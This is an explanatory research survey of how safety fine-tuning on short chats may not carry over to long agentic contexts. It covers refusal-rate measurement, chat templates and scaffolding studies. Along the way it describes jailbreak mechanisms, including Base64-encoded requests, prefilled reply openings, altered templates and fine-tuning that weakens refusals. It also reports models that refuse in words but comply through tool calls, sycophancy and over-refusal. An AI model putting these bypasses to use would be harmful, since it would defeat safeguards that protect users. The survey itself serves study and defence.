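# The mismatch between safety training formats and deployment contexts in language models

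## How safety behaviour is trained, and what a deployed model reads

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Companies that offer these models as assistants also put them through safety fine-tuning, a later stage of training that teaches them to refuse harmful requests, be honest and behave well. Much of the data for this stage consists of short chats in which a person asks for something and the model answers. But many models now work as agents that search files, read web pages and run programs over many steps, and a request can sit among tens of thousands of tokens of other text. It is an open question how far the behaviour learned from short chats carries over to these settings.

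A model's context is everything it reads before its next output, including developer instructions, messages, documents and the results of earlier actions. The context format is the form this material takes, apart from the request it contains. It consists of the length, markup and number of turns, and whether there are documents and tools.

### The training stages

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of writing. It has no settled habit of answering questions, and may instead follow a question with more questions. It also has no habit of refusing requests.

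Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to produce the answers. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's researchers stopped after collecting 27,540 such pairs. They computed the training loss (the error that training reduces) only on the answer's tokens, so the model learns to answer the prompt but not to imitate it. In one of their safety examples, the user asks for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast of themselves, and a human annotator wrote an answer that declines and proposes constructive feedback instead.

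In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers instead of writing them. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score. For a context $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, the basic loss in *Llama 2* is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

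where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. In a widely adopted version, which *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) calls single-turn RL, the model receives a conversation so far and writes one reply, and the reward depends on that reply alone. A conversation with five user messages yields five separate training cases.

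Models are trained to refuse some requests, and this behaviour is usually measured by the refusal rate, the share of requests a model declines. A high rate is desirable on harmful requests but a fault on harmless ones, where it is called over-refusal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one possible source of the training signal. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, paid crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful replies and mark the more harmful of two responses at each turn, with the other counted as better. The chat then continued from the more harmful response, so later turns often follow earlier misbehaviour, which the researchers thought was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

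Honesty got less direct attention. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest, but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. In all three cases where the reward model was confidently wrong on a separate set of test comparisons, it scored a fluent but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance. Larger models improved on a test of truthfulness after this training, but such a procedure still rewards honesty as it appears to a rater reading a short chat.

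### From messages to one sequence of tokens

A chat application shows separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence. A chat template converts the messages into that sequence, adding special tokens that mark who is speaking and where the model's reply begins. Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used software library for language models, describes the process in its guide *Chat templates*. The developer supplies a list of messages, each labelled with a role, such as "user" for the person or "assistant" for the model. A "system" message, or system prompt, usually comes first and gives directions for the whole conversation; in the guide's example, it tells the model to talk like a pirate. The template puts the messages in order, wraps each in its markers, and for many models ends with the marker that opens an assistant message. Without that final marker, the model may continue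 the user's message instead of replying to it.

The base model does not determine which markers a chat model uses. Hugging Face compares two chat models fine-tuned from the same base model. One was trained with a pair of instruction markers around each user message, the other with a role label before every message, and both would perform far worse with the wrong markers. A chat model learns the format of an assistant turn and its safety behaviour in the same fine-tuning stage, from examples with the same markup.

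Part of a model's safety behaviour can also come from its system prompt. *TuCo* (2025) reproduces a Llama 2 system prompt with instructions to avoid harmful or illegal content and not to share false information when the model does not know the answer. A developer who replaces that prompt with one written for another product removes those instructions.

Tools add more text to the sequence. A tool definition describes a function that the model may call, including its name and arguments. A tool call is structured output that makes the surrounding software carry out an action, and the tool result is what the action returns, such as a web page or an error message. The *harmony utils* code in vLLM, a program for running language models, writes the function definitions into a developer message, which joins the other messages. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on a single format that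 covers conversation structure, reasoning and function calls.

An agent works in a loop. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) breaks the work of coding agents into steps in which the model reads the context and writes a tool call, and the software appends the result. The model then reads the whole context again, and the loop continues until it gives a final answer and control returns to the user. The context mostly grows. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Manage tool context*, a long agent loop might produce hundreds of intermediate results, and developers can have the software clear out old ones. At every step, the user's request, a paragraph from a stranger's web page and a program's output all reach the network as tokens, distinguished only by markers, position and content.

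### One request, two contexts

Suppose a safety dataset contains a request of about 50 tokens for an email that impersonates a company's payroll office and tricks staff into giving up their passwords. Suppose also that a user makes the same request, word for word, to an agent that has been working for some time. The token counts below are illustrative and exclude the template's markers.

| Part of the context | Safety dataset | Agent |
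|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0 | 3,000 |
| Tool definitions | 0 | 7,000 |
| Earlier messages from user and model | 0 | 5,000 |
| Earlier tool calls | 0 | 3,000 |
| Documents and tool results | 0 | 41,950 |
| The harmful request | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **50** | **60,000** |

The agent's context is 1,200 times as long, and the request makes up less than a tenth of one per cent of it. Dilution is the name for this fall in the harmful text's share as harmless text is added. Other things change along with the length:

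- In the short chat, the model's reply comes straight after the request. In the agent's context, several tool results may lie in between.
- Most of the agent's context comes from neither the user nor the developer, and harmful text could itself arrive in a document.
- The agent's context already records many turns in which the model did as it was told.
- The agent can answer with a tool call. In the training data a refusal is a polite sentence; here it may also mean not calling the function that sends the email.

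Because all of this changes at once, a lower refusal rate in the agent's context would not show which change was responsible.

A context of 60,000 tokens is ordinary for some kinds of work and high for others. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, analysed more than 121 million model calls from Microsoft's office products. In a research agent, the median context grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the thirtieth call. The agent's median session has 13 calls, so fewer than half of its sessions reach that point, and the median session in the company's chat product has only three. Contexts are longer in coding agents. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected from 43 developers, the median model call took in about 119,000 tokens of earlier context and 875 new ones, and wrote 214. The developers gathered the data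 from their own daily work, so it is not a random sample of users. Prompts are much shorter on the model marketplace OpenRouter. *State of AI* (2026), a study of its traffic, reports an average of just over 6,000 tokens in late 2025, up from about 1,500, with programming requests routinely above 20,000.

### How long the safety examples are

The best-known public safety dataset is HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues. Its core red-teaming part, collected by trying to provoke bad behaviour in order to find it, has 42,000 comparisons, about four per conversation. Meta's researchers later measured its harmlessness data for *Llama 2* and found an average of 3.0 turns and 152.5 tokens per example, with 15.7 tokens in the prompt and 46.4 in the response. Earlier turns presumably account for the rest.

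The examples in *BeaverTails* are shorter still. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took their prompts largely from the opening questions of Anthropic's red-teaming dialogues, then had a small model write several responses to each. The prompts average 13.61 words and the responses 61.38 words, and each of the 333,963 labelled items is one question with one answer. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a median of 12 tokens and a maximum of 139 for a sample of 8,000 prompts. The longest prompt in that sample would fill about 0.25% of the agent's context in the table.

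Examples in newer collections vary more in length. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports an average of 142 tokens for the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, which disguise the request, and 18 for the plain requests in HarmBench, a test set. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built the long-context training set in *LongSafety* specifically because collections like HH-RLHF and BeaverTails are short. Its examples average 40,900 tokens, which makes it an exception.

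It is harder to find out what companies use internally, and the few published figures are ageing. The human preference data described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) averaged 3.8 turns and 1,041.6 tokens per example, though it covers far more than safety. Reasoning and tools examples made up 5.89% of the comparisons and were shorter, averaging 707.7 tokens. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models used chats without tool calls.

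### The problem stated formally

Let $x$ be a context and $\pi_\theta$ a model with parameters $\theta$. Safety fine-tuning looks for parameters that make the average loss small over contexts from a training distribution $D_{\text{train}}$:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{train}}}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta, x)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which penalises a low probability for the annotator's answer in supervised fine-tuning and a low reward in reinforcement learning. In deployment, contexts come from a different distribution, $D_{\text{deploy}}$, and the average loss over that distribution is what matters to the public.

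Suppose two models behave identically on every context that $D_{\text{train}}$ can produce. One refuses to write the payroll email wherever the request appears. The other refuses when the request stands alone but complies when it follows 50,000 tokens of tool results. If no training context resembles that long context, both models have the same training loss $L$, which gives no reason to prefer either. Contexts unlike the training examples are called out-of-distribution.

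This does not prove that safety training fails outside chat. Where the safety loss does not determine the model's behaviour, that behaviour depends on pretraining, other fine-tuning, the architecture and the path that training took. These often produce sensible results. BeaverTails has fewer than 17,000 distinct prompts, and no dataset could list every harmful request, yet fine-tuned models do refuse requests that were not in their training data. But a low training loss is not evidence of good behaviour in a new format, so that behaviour has to be measured.

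The reward model has the same weakness because it also learned from a limited set of contexts. Bai and colleagues trusted its scores "at least on-distribution", and Meta's team collected fresh comparisons before each new round of training because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar outputs. Running reinforcement learning on agent contexts with a reward model trained on short chats would therefore leave part of the mismatch in place, since the reward model would be scoring unfamiliar outputs.

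For measurement it helps to split the context into a request $q$ and a format $f$. Let $R(f)$ be the refusal rate over a fixed set of requests when each appears in format $f$. The format gap between formats $f$ and $f'$ is then

$$R(f) - R(f').$$

If a model refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests in short chats and 70% of the same requests in agent contexts, the gap is 25 percentage points. The same subtraction works for other safety measures, such as the share of honest answers. If the model refuses more harmless requests in agent contexts than in short chats, the change of format has made over-refusal worse.

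Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the underlying problem an early name, "mismatched generalization", in *Jailbroken*, a study of why people could talk the chatbots of that time out of their refusals. Pretraining uses more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that its safety training never covered. Their clearest example was Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned enough Base64 in pretraining to follow encoded instructions, and it answered encoded requests that it refused in plain English. They supposed that safety training had contained no input so unnatural. They also listed cases where the request was not disguised, including a long run of unrelated instructions and a demand for output in JSON, a data format that software commonly uses for tool calls.

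The results are from 2023 and cover GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They concern attackers who rewrote a message to get past the refusal but could not change the system prompt or the earlier turns. An agent's context can drift away from the training examples without an attacker, just because the task runs long. Wei and colleagues also described another cause of failure, "competing objectives", where training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. An agent instructed to finish a task may face the same conflict. Adding training examples in the missing format addresses a lack of coverage, but a conflict between two goals could persist even in a format that the training data covers well.

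## Separating the effect of format from the effect of the test

To measure a format gap, a researcher puts each request in a fixed set to the same model in two formats and compares the answers request by request. Let $s_i(f)$ be 1 if the model refuses request $i$ in format $f$, and 0 if it does not. The difference for that request is

$$d_i = s_i(f) - s_i(f'),$$

and the average difference $\bar d$ over all $n$ requests equals the format gap $R(f) - R(f')$. Its standard error, which estimates how much the result would vary with a different sample of requests, is

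$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2}.$$

The 95% confidence interval is $\bar d \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired calculation for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for comparing one model in two formats.

Pairing helps because some requests are so blatant that a model refuses them in any format, and comparing each request with itself across formats removes that variation. Suppose, as before, that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in short chats and 70% in agent contexts, and that the test has 200 requests. The model refuses 138 of them in both formats, 52 only in the chat, 2 only in the agent context and 8 in neither. The gap is 25 points, with an interval of about 19 to 31 with pairing and about 18 to 32 without it. Pairing narrows the interval more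 when the model's refusals overlap more between the two formats.

The formula assumes that the requests are independent, but ten paraphrases of one request are not independent. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions. It also uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. For a format gap, this would mean running one format twice to measure how much the results differ by chance. Smaller gaps take more questions to detect. Miller calculates that, with plausible settings, detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes about 969 questions.

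To show that two formats give practically the same result, a researcher fixes a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and checks that the whole confidence interval for the difference between them (usually a 90% interval) lies within that margin. An interval that includes zero does not show this by itself, since the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

### Three confounds

Even a precisely measured gap may come from a confound, something that changes along with the format and could produce the gap by itself.

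Scoring often changes with the format. A refusal in a short chat tends to open with a stock apology, which a list of key phrases will catch, but an agent's output is longer and more varied. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of replies to 450 prompts, and a trained classifier agreed on 96.3%. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a hand check of 67 answers that a phrase filter had flagged as refusals. The filter was wrong about four, all of them substantive answers of roughly 500 to 1,350 characters with a refusal-like phrase in the middle. Error rates like these would matter little if they were equal in both formats, but they probably rise with the length of the answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that rigid scoring produced much of the apparent sensitivity to wording in tests of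 ability. Across 12 prompt templates, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy on science questions fell from 0.28 to 0.005 when a judge model replaced the rigid scorer.

A model that has lost the ability to do a harmful task can appear to refuse it. For example, an agent may fail to leak a file only because it cannot find it. In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 356 tasks with real tools, and about 35% to 49% of the runs failed before the agent reached any unsafe choice. A script that checks only the final state of the computer would count those runs as safe, so the researchers excluded them from their rates of unsafe behaviour. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, labels such cases "Incapable", and they made up 12.5% of its runs. Sometimes the environment prevents the harm, as in *AgentAbstain*'s (2026) examples of a tool error and an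 account without enough money. Long inputs raise the same problem, because a scorer may count a confused answer to a padded request as a refusal.

Moving a request into a new format can also change the request. A question that begins "which of the following" makes no sense without its options. A chat model might be asked to write the payroll email from the earlier example, but an agent with a mail tool might be asked to send it, which is closer to actual harm. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a restructured prompt for a judge model as a new measuring instrument that needs its own checks. The same caution applies to a rewritten safety question.

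### Choosing an answer and writing one

Much of the evidence on format sensitivity comes from tests of ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that this evidence is a reason to test whether format affects safety scores, but does not show that it does. However, researchers have directly compared multiple-choice and open-ended safety questions.

In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) wrote safety questions on five topics, including privacy and legality, and put them to 14 chat models in open-ended and multiple-choice form. GPT-4 judged the open-ended answers, and the multiple-choice questions required the model to pick a safe answer over a harmful one. The models averaged about 95% on the open-ended questions and 51% on the multiple-choice ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped only from 100% to 96%, but MOSS-SFT dropped from 94.67% to 10.67%.

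To check whether the models were simply less able to answer multiple-choice questions, the researchers also put 100 science questions in both open-ended and multiple-choice form, and the average scores differed by only about 5 points. They concluded that many models had learned the style of a safe answer without learning what makes it safe, and cited the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues had described. Fine-tuning two models on the safe answers in open-ended form brought both to 100% on the open-ended questions, but one model's multiple-choice score rose by only 12 points and the other's fell by 4. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice safety questions from another dataset did help, and one model gained 69 points on a combined score that gives credit only when a model is safe in both forms.

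The gap is probably too large to be entirely an artefact, but the scoring inflates it. Wang and colleagues counted a multiple-choice safety question as correct only if the model chose the right answer every time they reordered the options, and they describe no such rule for the science questions. A model that always picked the first option would score zero on safety under this rule. The percentages also imply that there were only 75 safety questions.

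### Scaffolds and answer options

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, provides the strongest evidence so far that some reported gaps come from measurement. A scaffold is software that splits up or loops a model's work. The study compares direct prompting with three of them:

- In ReAct, the model reasons, may call a simple tool, reads the result and continues, for up to five rounds.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
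- In map-reduce, the model splits the task into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

The six models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for stereotyped answers to questions about people from different social groups. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common false beliefs. The sycophancy test checks whether a model sides with the user's stated opinion. The fourth benchmark measures over-refusal using prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, most of them harmless requests that look harmful. A judge model scored the fourth benchmark. The other three are multiple-choice, and a program read off the chosen letter. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and analysed 60,112 scored answers.

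With direct prompting, 75.9% of answers counted as safe. Map-reduce lowered that share by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one extra failure for every 14 questions. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered it by 0.8 points, within the 2-point equivalence margin Gringras had set in advance. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, but map-reduce still lowered the share by 5.6 points when that model was left out.

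The equivalence holds for the four benchmarks together. Separately, they show larger changes, here in percentage points relative to direct prompting:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48 | +6.68 |

Only four of these twelve comparisons pass the 2-point test. The multi-agent loss on BBQ came from questions that the passage answers, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Accuracy rose slightly on questions that the passage leaves open, so the loss does not mean that the models became more prejudiced. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and made the instructions to look for bias stricter. The models then responded "unknown" to 31.6% of the questions that the passage answers, up from 9.4%, and BBQ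 scores this excess caution as a loss of safety.

Map-reduce failed differently, by dropping the answer options. The call that split up the task received them but rarely copied them into the sub-questions. In a traced sample, signs of answer options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the workers. The workers therefore answered open-ended questions, and the final call, which did receive the options, had to convert their answers into a letter. On BBQ, a worker that isn't given the option "cannot be determined" may name a person instead.

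Gringras then put the answer options back into every worker's prompt for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers with direct prompting and 157 under map-reduce; with the options restored, it gave 186. The change recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested, but none of Llama 4's 7.5-point loss. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so restoring the options may not explain the whole recovery. Still, a good part of the apparent drop in safety under the scaffold came from questions that were missing their answer options.

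A separate experiment measured the effect of answer format with 220 matched questions and five models. The models scored higher on open-ended versions than on multiple-choice ones, by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 9.2 points lower on the open-ended versions, so that format was not simply easier. The top model on sycophancy also changed, from GPT-5.2 in the multiple-choice version to Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for one Llama model, which showed significant bias on unambiguous questions when it chose from options and almost none when it wrote freely.

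This comparison is also confounded because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones. The range of about 5 to 20 points on the safety tests therefore reflects both format and scorer. Gringras attributes the gaps to measurement rather than a change in underlying safety, but this design cannot fully separate the two. Conversion to the open-ended format also left three MMLU items referring to options that had been removed. Excluding those items reduced the multiple-choice advantage under direct prompting from 8.8 points to 6.0.

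### What averages and scoring rules conceal

On the sycophancy test, map-reduce moved two models in opposite directions, which shows that a scaffold's average effect doesn't reliably predict its effect on a particular model. Across models, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion was 33.8% with direct prompting and 34.2% under map-reduce. But Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out. One possible reason for the difference is that Opus's sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions about twice as often as Llama 4's, and answers were more sycophantic where this happened. Gringras found this correlation after the fact, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

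Cancellation also affects the study's breakdown of the variance in scores by source. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. The benchmark figure is high largely because some tests are much harder than others. Direct prompting, for example, scored 90.8% on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy. The scaffold figure is low partly because gains and losses offset each other, so it does not show that scaffolds are harmless. On TruthfulQA alone, DeepSeek's best and worst configurations differed by 47.5 points.

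An earlier version of the study used key phrases to detect refusals, contrary to the registered plan. Gringras rescored the answers with a judge model and compared five exploratory findings under the two methods. The keyword scorer had created, reversed or overstated four of them. DeepSeek had seemed to become 14.2 points softer on borderline requests, but with the judge model the shift was 3.6 points the other way. The share of sub-calls that appeared to leak information fell from 39.3% to 4.4% after rescoring. Only a drop in over-refusal under map-reduce stayed about the same, at 15.3 points with key phrases and 13.7 with the judge model.

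Smaller scoring choices also mattered. Opus 4.6 lost 14.7 points under map-reduce on the multiple-choice tests when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, and 10.7 when they were left out. In a side test of commercial agent software, a program that searched for a capital letter counted the pronoun "I" as an answer. Correcting this error reduced the gap between two products from 48 points to 15. Gringras found it by reading the raw outputs, after the statistical checks had missed it.

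The study covers bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal, but it gives much less evidence about harmful requests, because only 125 of its 2,617 questions were requests that a model should refuse. On these, Llama 4's refusal rate fell from 94.4% with direct prompting to 83.2% under map-reduce. Lost answer options cannot explain that drop, since these prompts had none. The main analysis also used only short contexts, and the only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt, so no model could do harm by calling one. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which presents matched requests as chats and as tool calls, reports that models often refused a request in words but went on to carry it out with a tool.

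## Chat markup and the wording of requests

In the smallest format mismatch, the harmful request is still short and alone in the context, and only its phrasing or the markup around it changes. Even these small changes have turned refusals into answers, partly because safety tuning mostly affects the first few tokens of the reply.

### The first tokens of the reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far tuning moves a model at each position in a reply. Take a context $x$ and a reply $y$, and let the tuned model and its base model each predict token $k$ after reading the context and the reply up to that point. The per-token divergence is

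$$D_k = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \sum_v \pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where $v$ runs over every possible token. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over many replies, and it is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one of them starts a refusal. If the tuned model gives that token 90% and the base model 10%, the divergence is 1.76. At 60% against 50%, it is 0.02.

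One test used harmful answers that a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards had written in response to 330 harmful instructions. The predictions of tuned Llama 2 and Gemma models differed from those of their base models far more over the first few tokens of these answers than later on, when the two sets of predictions were similar. Supplying more of an answer's opening raised the share of harmful completions from near zero to over 50%.

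Refusals begin in very few ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions. Such openings reduce harmful answers even from a base model, which has had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but this fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on which of five refusing phrases its reply had to start with. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Safety tuning can therefore prevent many harmful answers by making a refusing phrase likely while barely changing the rest of the model.

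Qi and colleagues suggest why training stops there. Annotators do not write half of a harmful answer and then refuse, so supervised examples never show a recovery from a harmful beginning. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it receives no penalty for how it would continue one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it, and training raises that token's raw score in proportion to $1-p$. This factor is 0.98 for an opening word that the base model gives 2%, but only 0.05 for a token at 95% later in the refusal, where words are easier to predict. They prove that if the base model gives every later token a probability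 above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is initially below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where the constant $C$ limits how strongly the parameters affect the raw scores. In two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the first positions, but only to around 0.5, where the bound is $C$ and guarantees no reduction. The measurements therefore support only a weaker tendency in the same direction as the theorem's idealised case.

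*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes a more general cause of shallow safety training. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so they collect training signal from many terms of the loss, in supervised and reinforcement learning alike. Two methods from 2026 suggest that this is not the whole cause, because the effects of their training extend beyond the first tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and the divergence on safety data stays high throughout the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before it writes a token that stands for its decision. The difference between this model and an unaligned counterpart spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Where the effect of safety training is concentrated seems to depend on where the training replies place the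 decision, which is at the first word in a dataset full of replies that begin "I cannot".

*ShallowDefend* still describes current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues, who measured much older models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) has newer evidence from 32 models and eight commercial ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It reports continuing risks in services that let users write the start of the reply or that offer plain text completion. The three safest models, two of them OpenAI's gpt-oss models, all reason before they answer.

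Training can also teach a model to refuse partway through a reply. Qi and colleagues did this with examples that begin as a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, combined such examples with random removal of the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations along which refused and answered requests differ. Across four model families, the combination cut the success of six kinds of attack by about 95%. Both methods vary the reply but not the format of the context.

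### Decisions at the chat template

Chat templates insert a few fixed tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a model refuses depends too heavily on these tokens. They studied six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests of equal token length.

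The first analysis covered attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier positions when it predicts the next token. Each layer has many attention heads, which weight those positions differently. Many heads put less weight on the request and more on the chat template when the request was harmful. One head in Llama 3 focused on the noun "tea" in a harmless request but on the template's word "assistant" in a harmful one.

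Attention weights alone do not show what causes a refusal, so the researchers also changed the models' internal states. They ran a harmful request and, without changing its wording, replaced the states at either the request or the template with states from a harmless request. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, then estimated whether the model was about to comply. Replacing the template's states in a small number of attention heads moved the model strongly towards compliance, while replacing the request's states did little. When the researchers kept the template replacement in place while the models wrote full replies, the models complied about as often as under specialised attacks, or more often.

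The models still use the request, because they compute the template's states from it. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, and the template tokens are the first to follow the complete request, so a summary of the request would naturally form there. A comparison with decisions unrelated to safety, such as which language to reply in, would help to show whether relying on the template is a shortcut specific to safety or how these models generally work.

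*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the markers keep this role later in the reply. Its experiments insert the tokens that open an assistant turn into the middle of an answer. A linear classifier could then separate harmful from harmless content at those tokens in models including Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss, and the separation improved as the answer went on. A model can therefore carry information about harm well past its opening words, even when it does not act on that information.

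### Templates changed between fine-tuning and use

If the markers matter this much, leaving them out should weaken refusals. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, with GPT-4 judging harmfulness. On DirectHarm4, a set of 400 harmful requests from categories that tend to expose failures, the model gave fully harmful answers to 11 requests (2.75%) with its chat markers and 47 (11.75%) without them. Even an unpaired calculation puts the gap between about 5 and 13 percentage points. On AdvBench, an older set of 520 direct requests, the rate was 0.19% with or without the markers.

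Their main question was what happens when a developer fine-tunes a chat model for a new purpose. They trained the model on school mathematics problems with one template, then tested it with the same template or a different one. The table gives the percentage of fully harmful answers on DirectHarm4 for three templates, all with chat markers. The plain template adds nothing else, the Alpaca template adds wording from a public instruction dataset, and the safety template adds Meta's safety prompt.

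| Template in fine-tuning | Tested with plain | Tested with Alpaca | Tested with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 |
| Plain | 11.00 | 20.50 | 1.08 |
| Alpaca | 8.08 | 46.42 | 1.00 |
| Safety | 6.83 | 18.92 | 18.08 |

For each test template, the model was least safe when fine-tuning had used the same one. Mismatched templates made the model safer in this case because fine-tuning on mathematics had weakened its refusals, an effect partly specific to the training template. The researchers therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at deployment. With the plain template in training and the safety template at deployment, the model solved 30.0% of the test problems, compared with 33.5% when both stages used the safety template. The recommended method also made GPT-3.5 Turbo safer, with 4.5% harmful answers compared with 27.0% when both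 stages used the safety prompt.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues also mixed 2,483 safety examples into the mathematics training, most of them a single sentence asking directly for something harmful. With the plain template used throughout, adding these examples reduced the rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm4, whose requests have a similar style, from 11% to 0.25%. On 100 requests that start as a mathematics problem and end in a harmful demand, the rate fell only from 22% to 14%, compared with 4% for the original model. All 100 are variations on one harmful request, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of harm.

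### Questions, instructions and other prompt types

Those safety examples came from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, in which Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) varied the wording of the safety data. They took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe responses, and converted each question into an instruction, so that a question about how to do something became an order to write a guide to it. They then fine-tuned early Llama models on 20,000 general instructions plus up to 2,000 safety examples, worded as questions, instructions or an even mix of the two.

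Models trained on safety questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on safety instructions or a mix of both. The question-trained models still had low average harm scores, so much of the training carried over. Increasing the safety data to 2,000 instructions made the model respond with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

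In the same study, a model trained without safety examples mostly gave safe replies when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but wrote in support of the claim when instructed to. Safety training cannot have caused this gap between formats. The two requests differ in substance as well as wording, since a person can reject a claim and still be able to argue for it.

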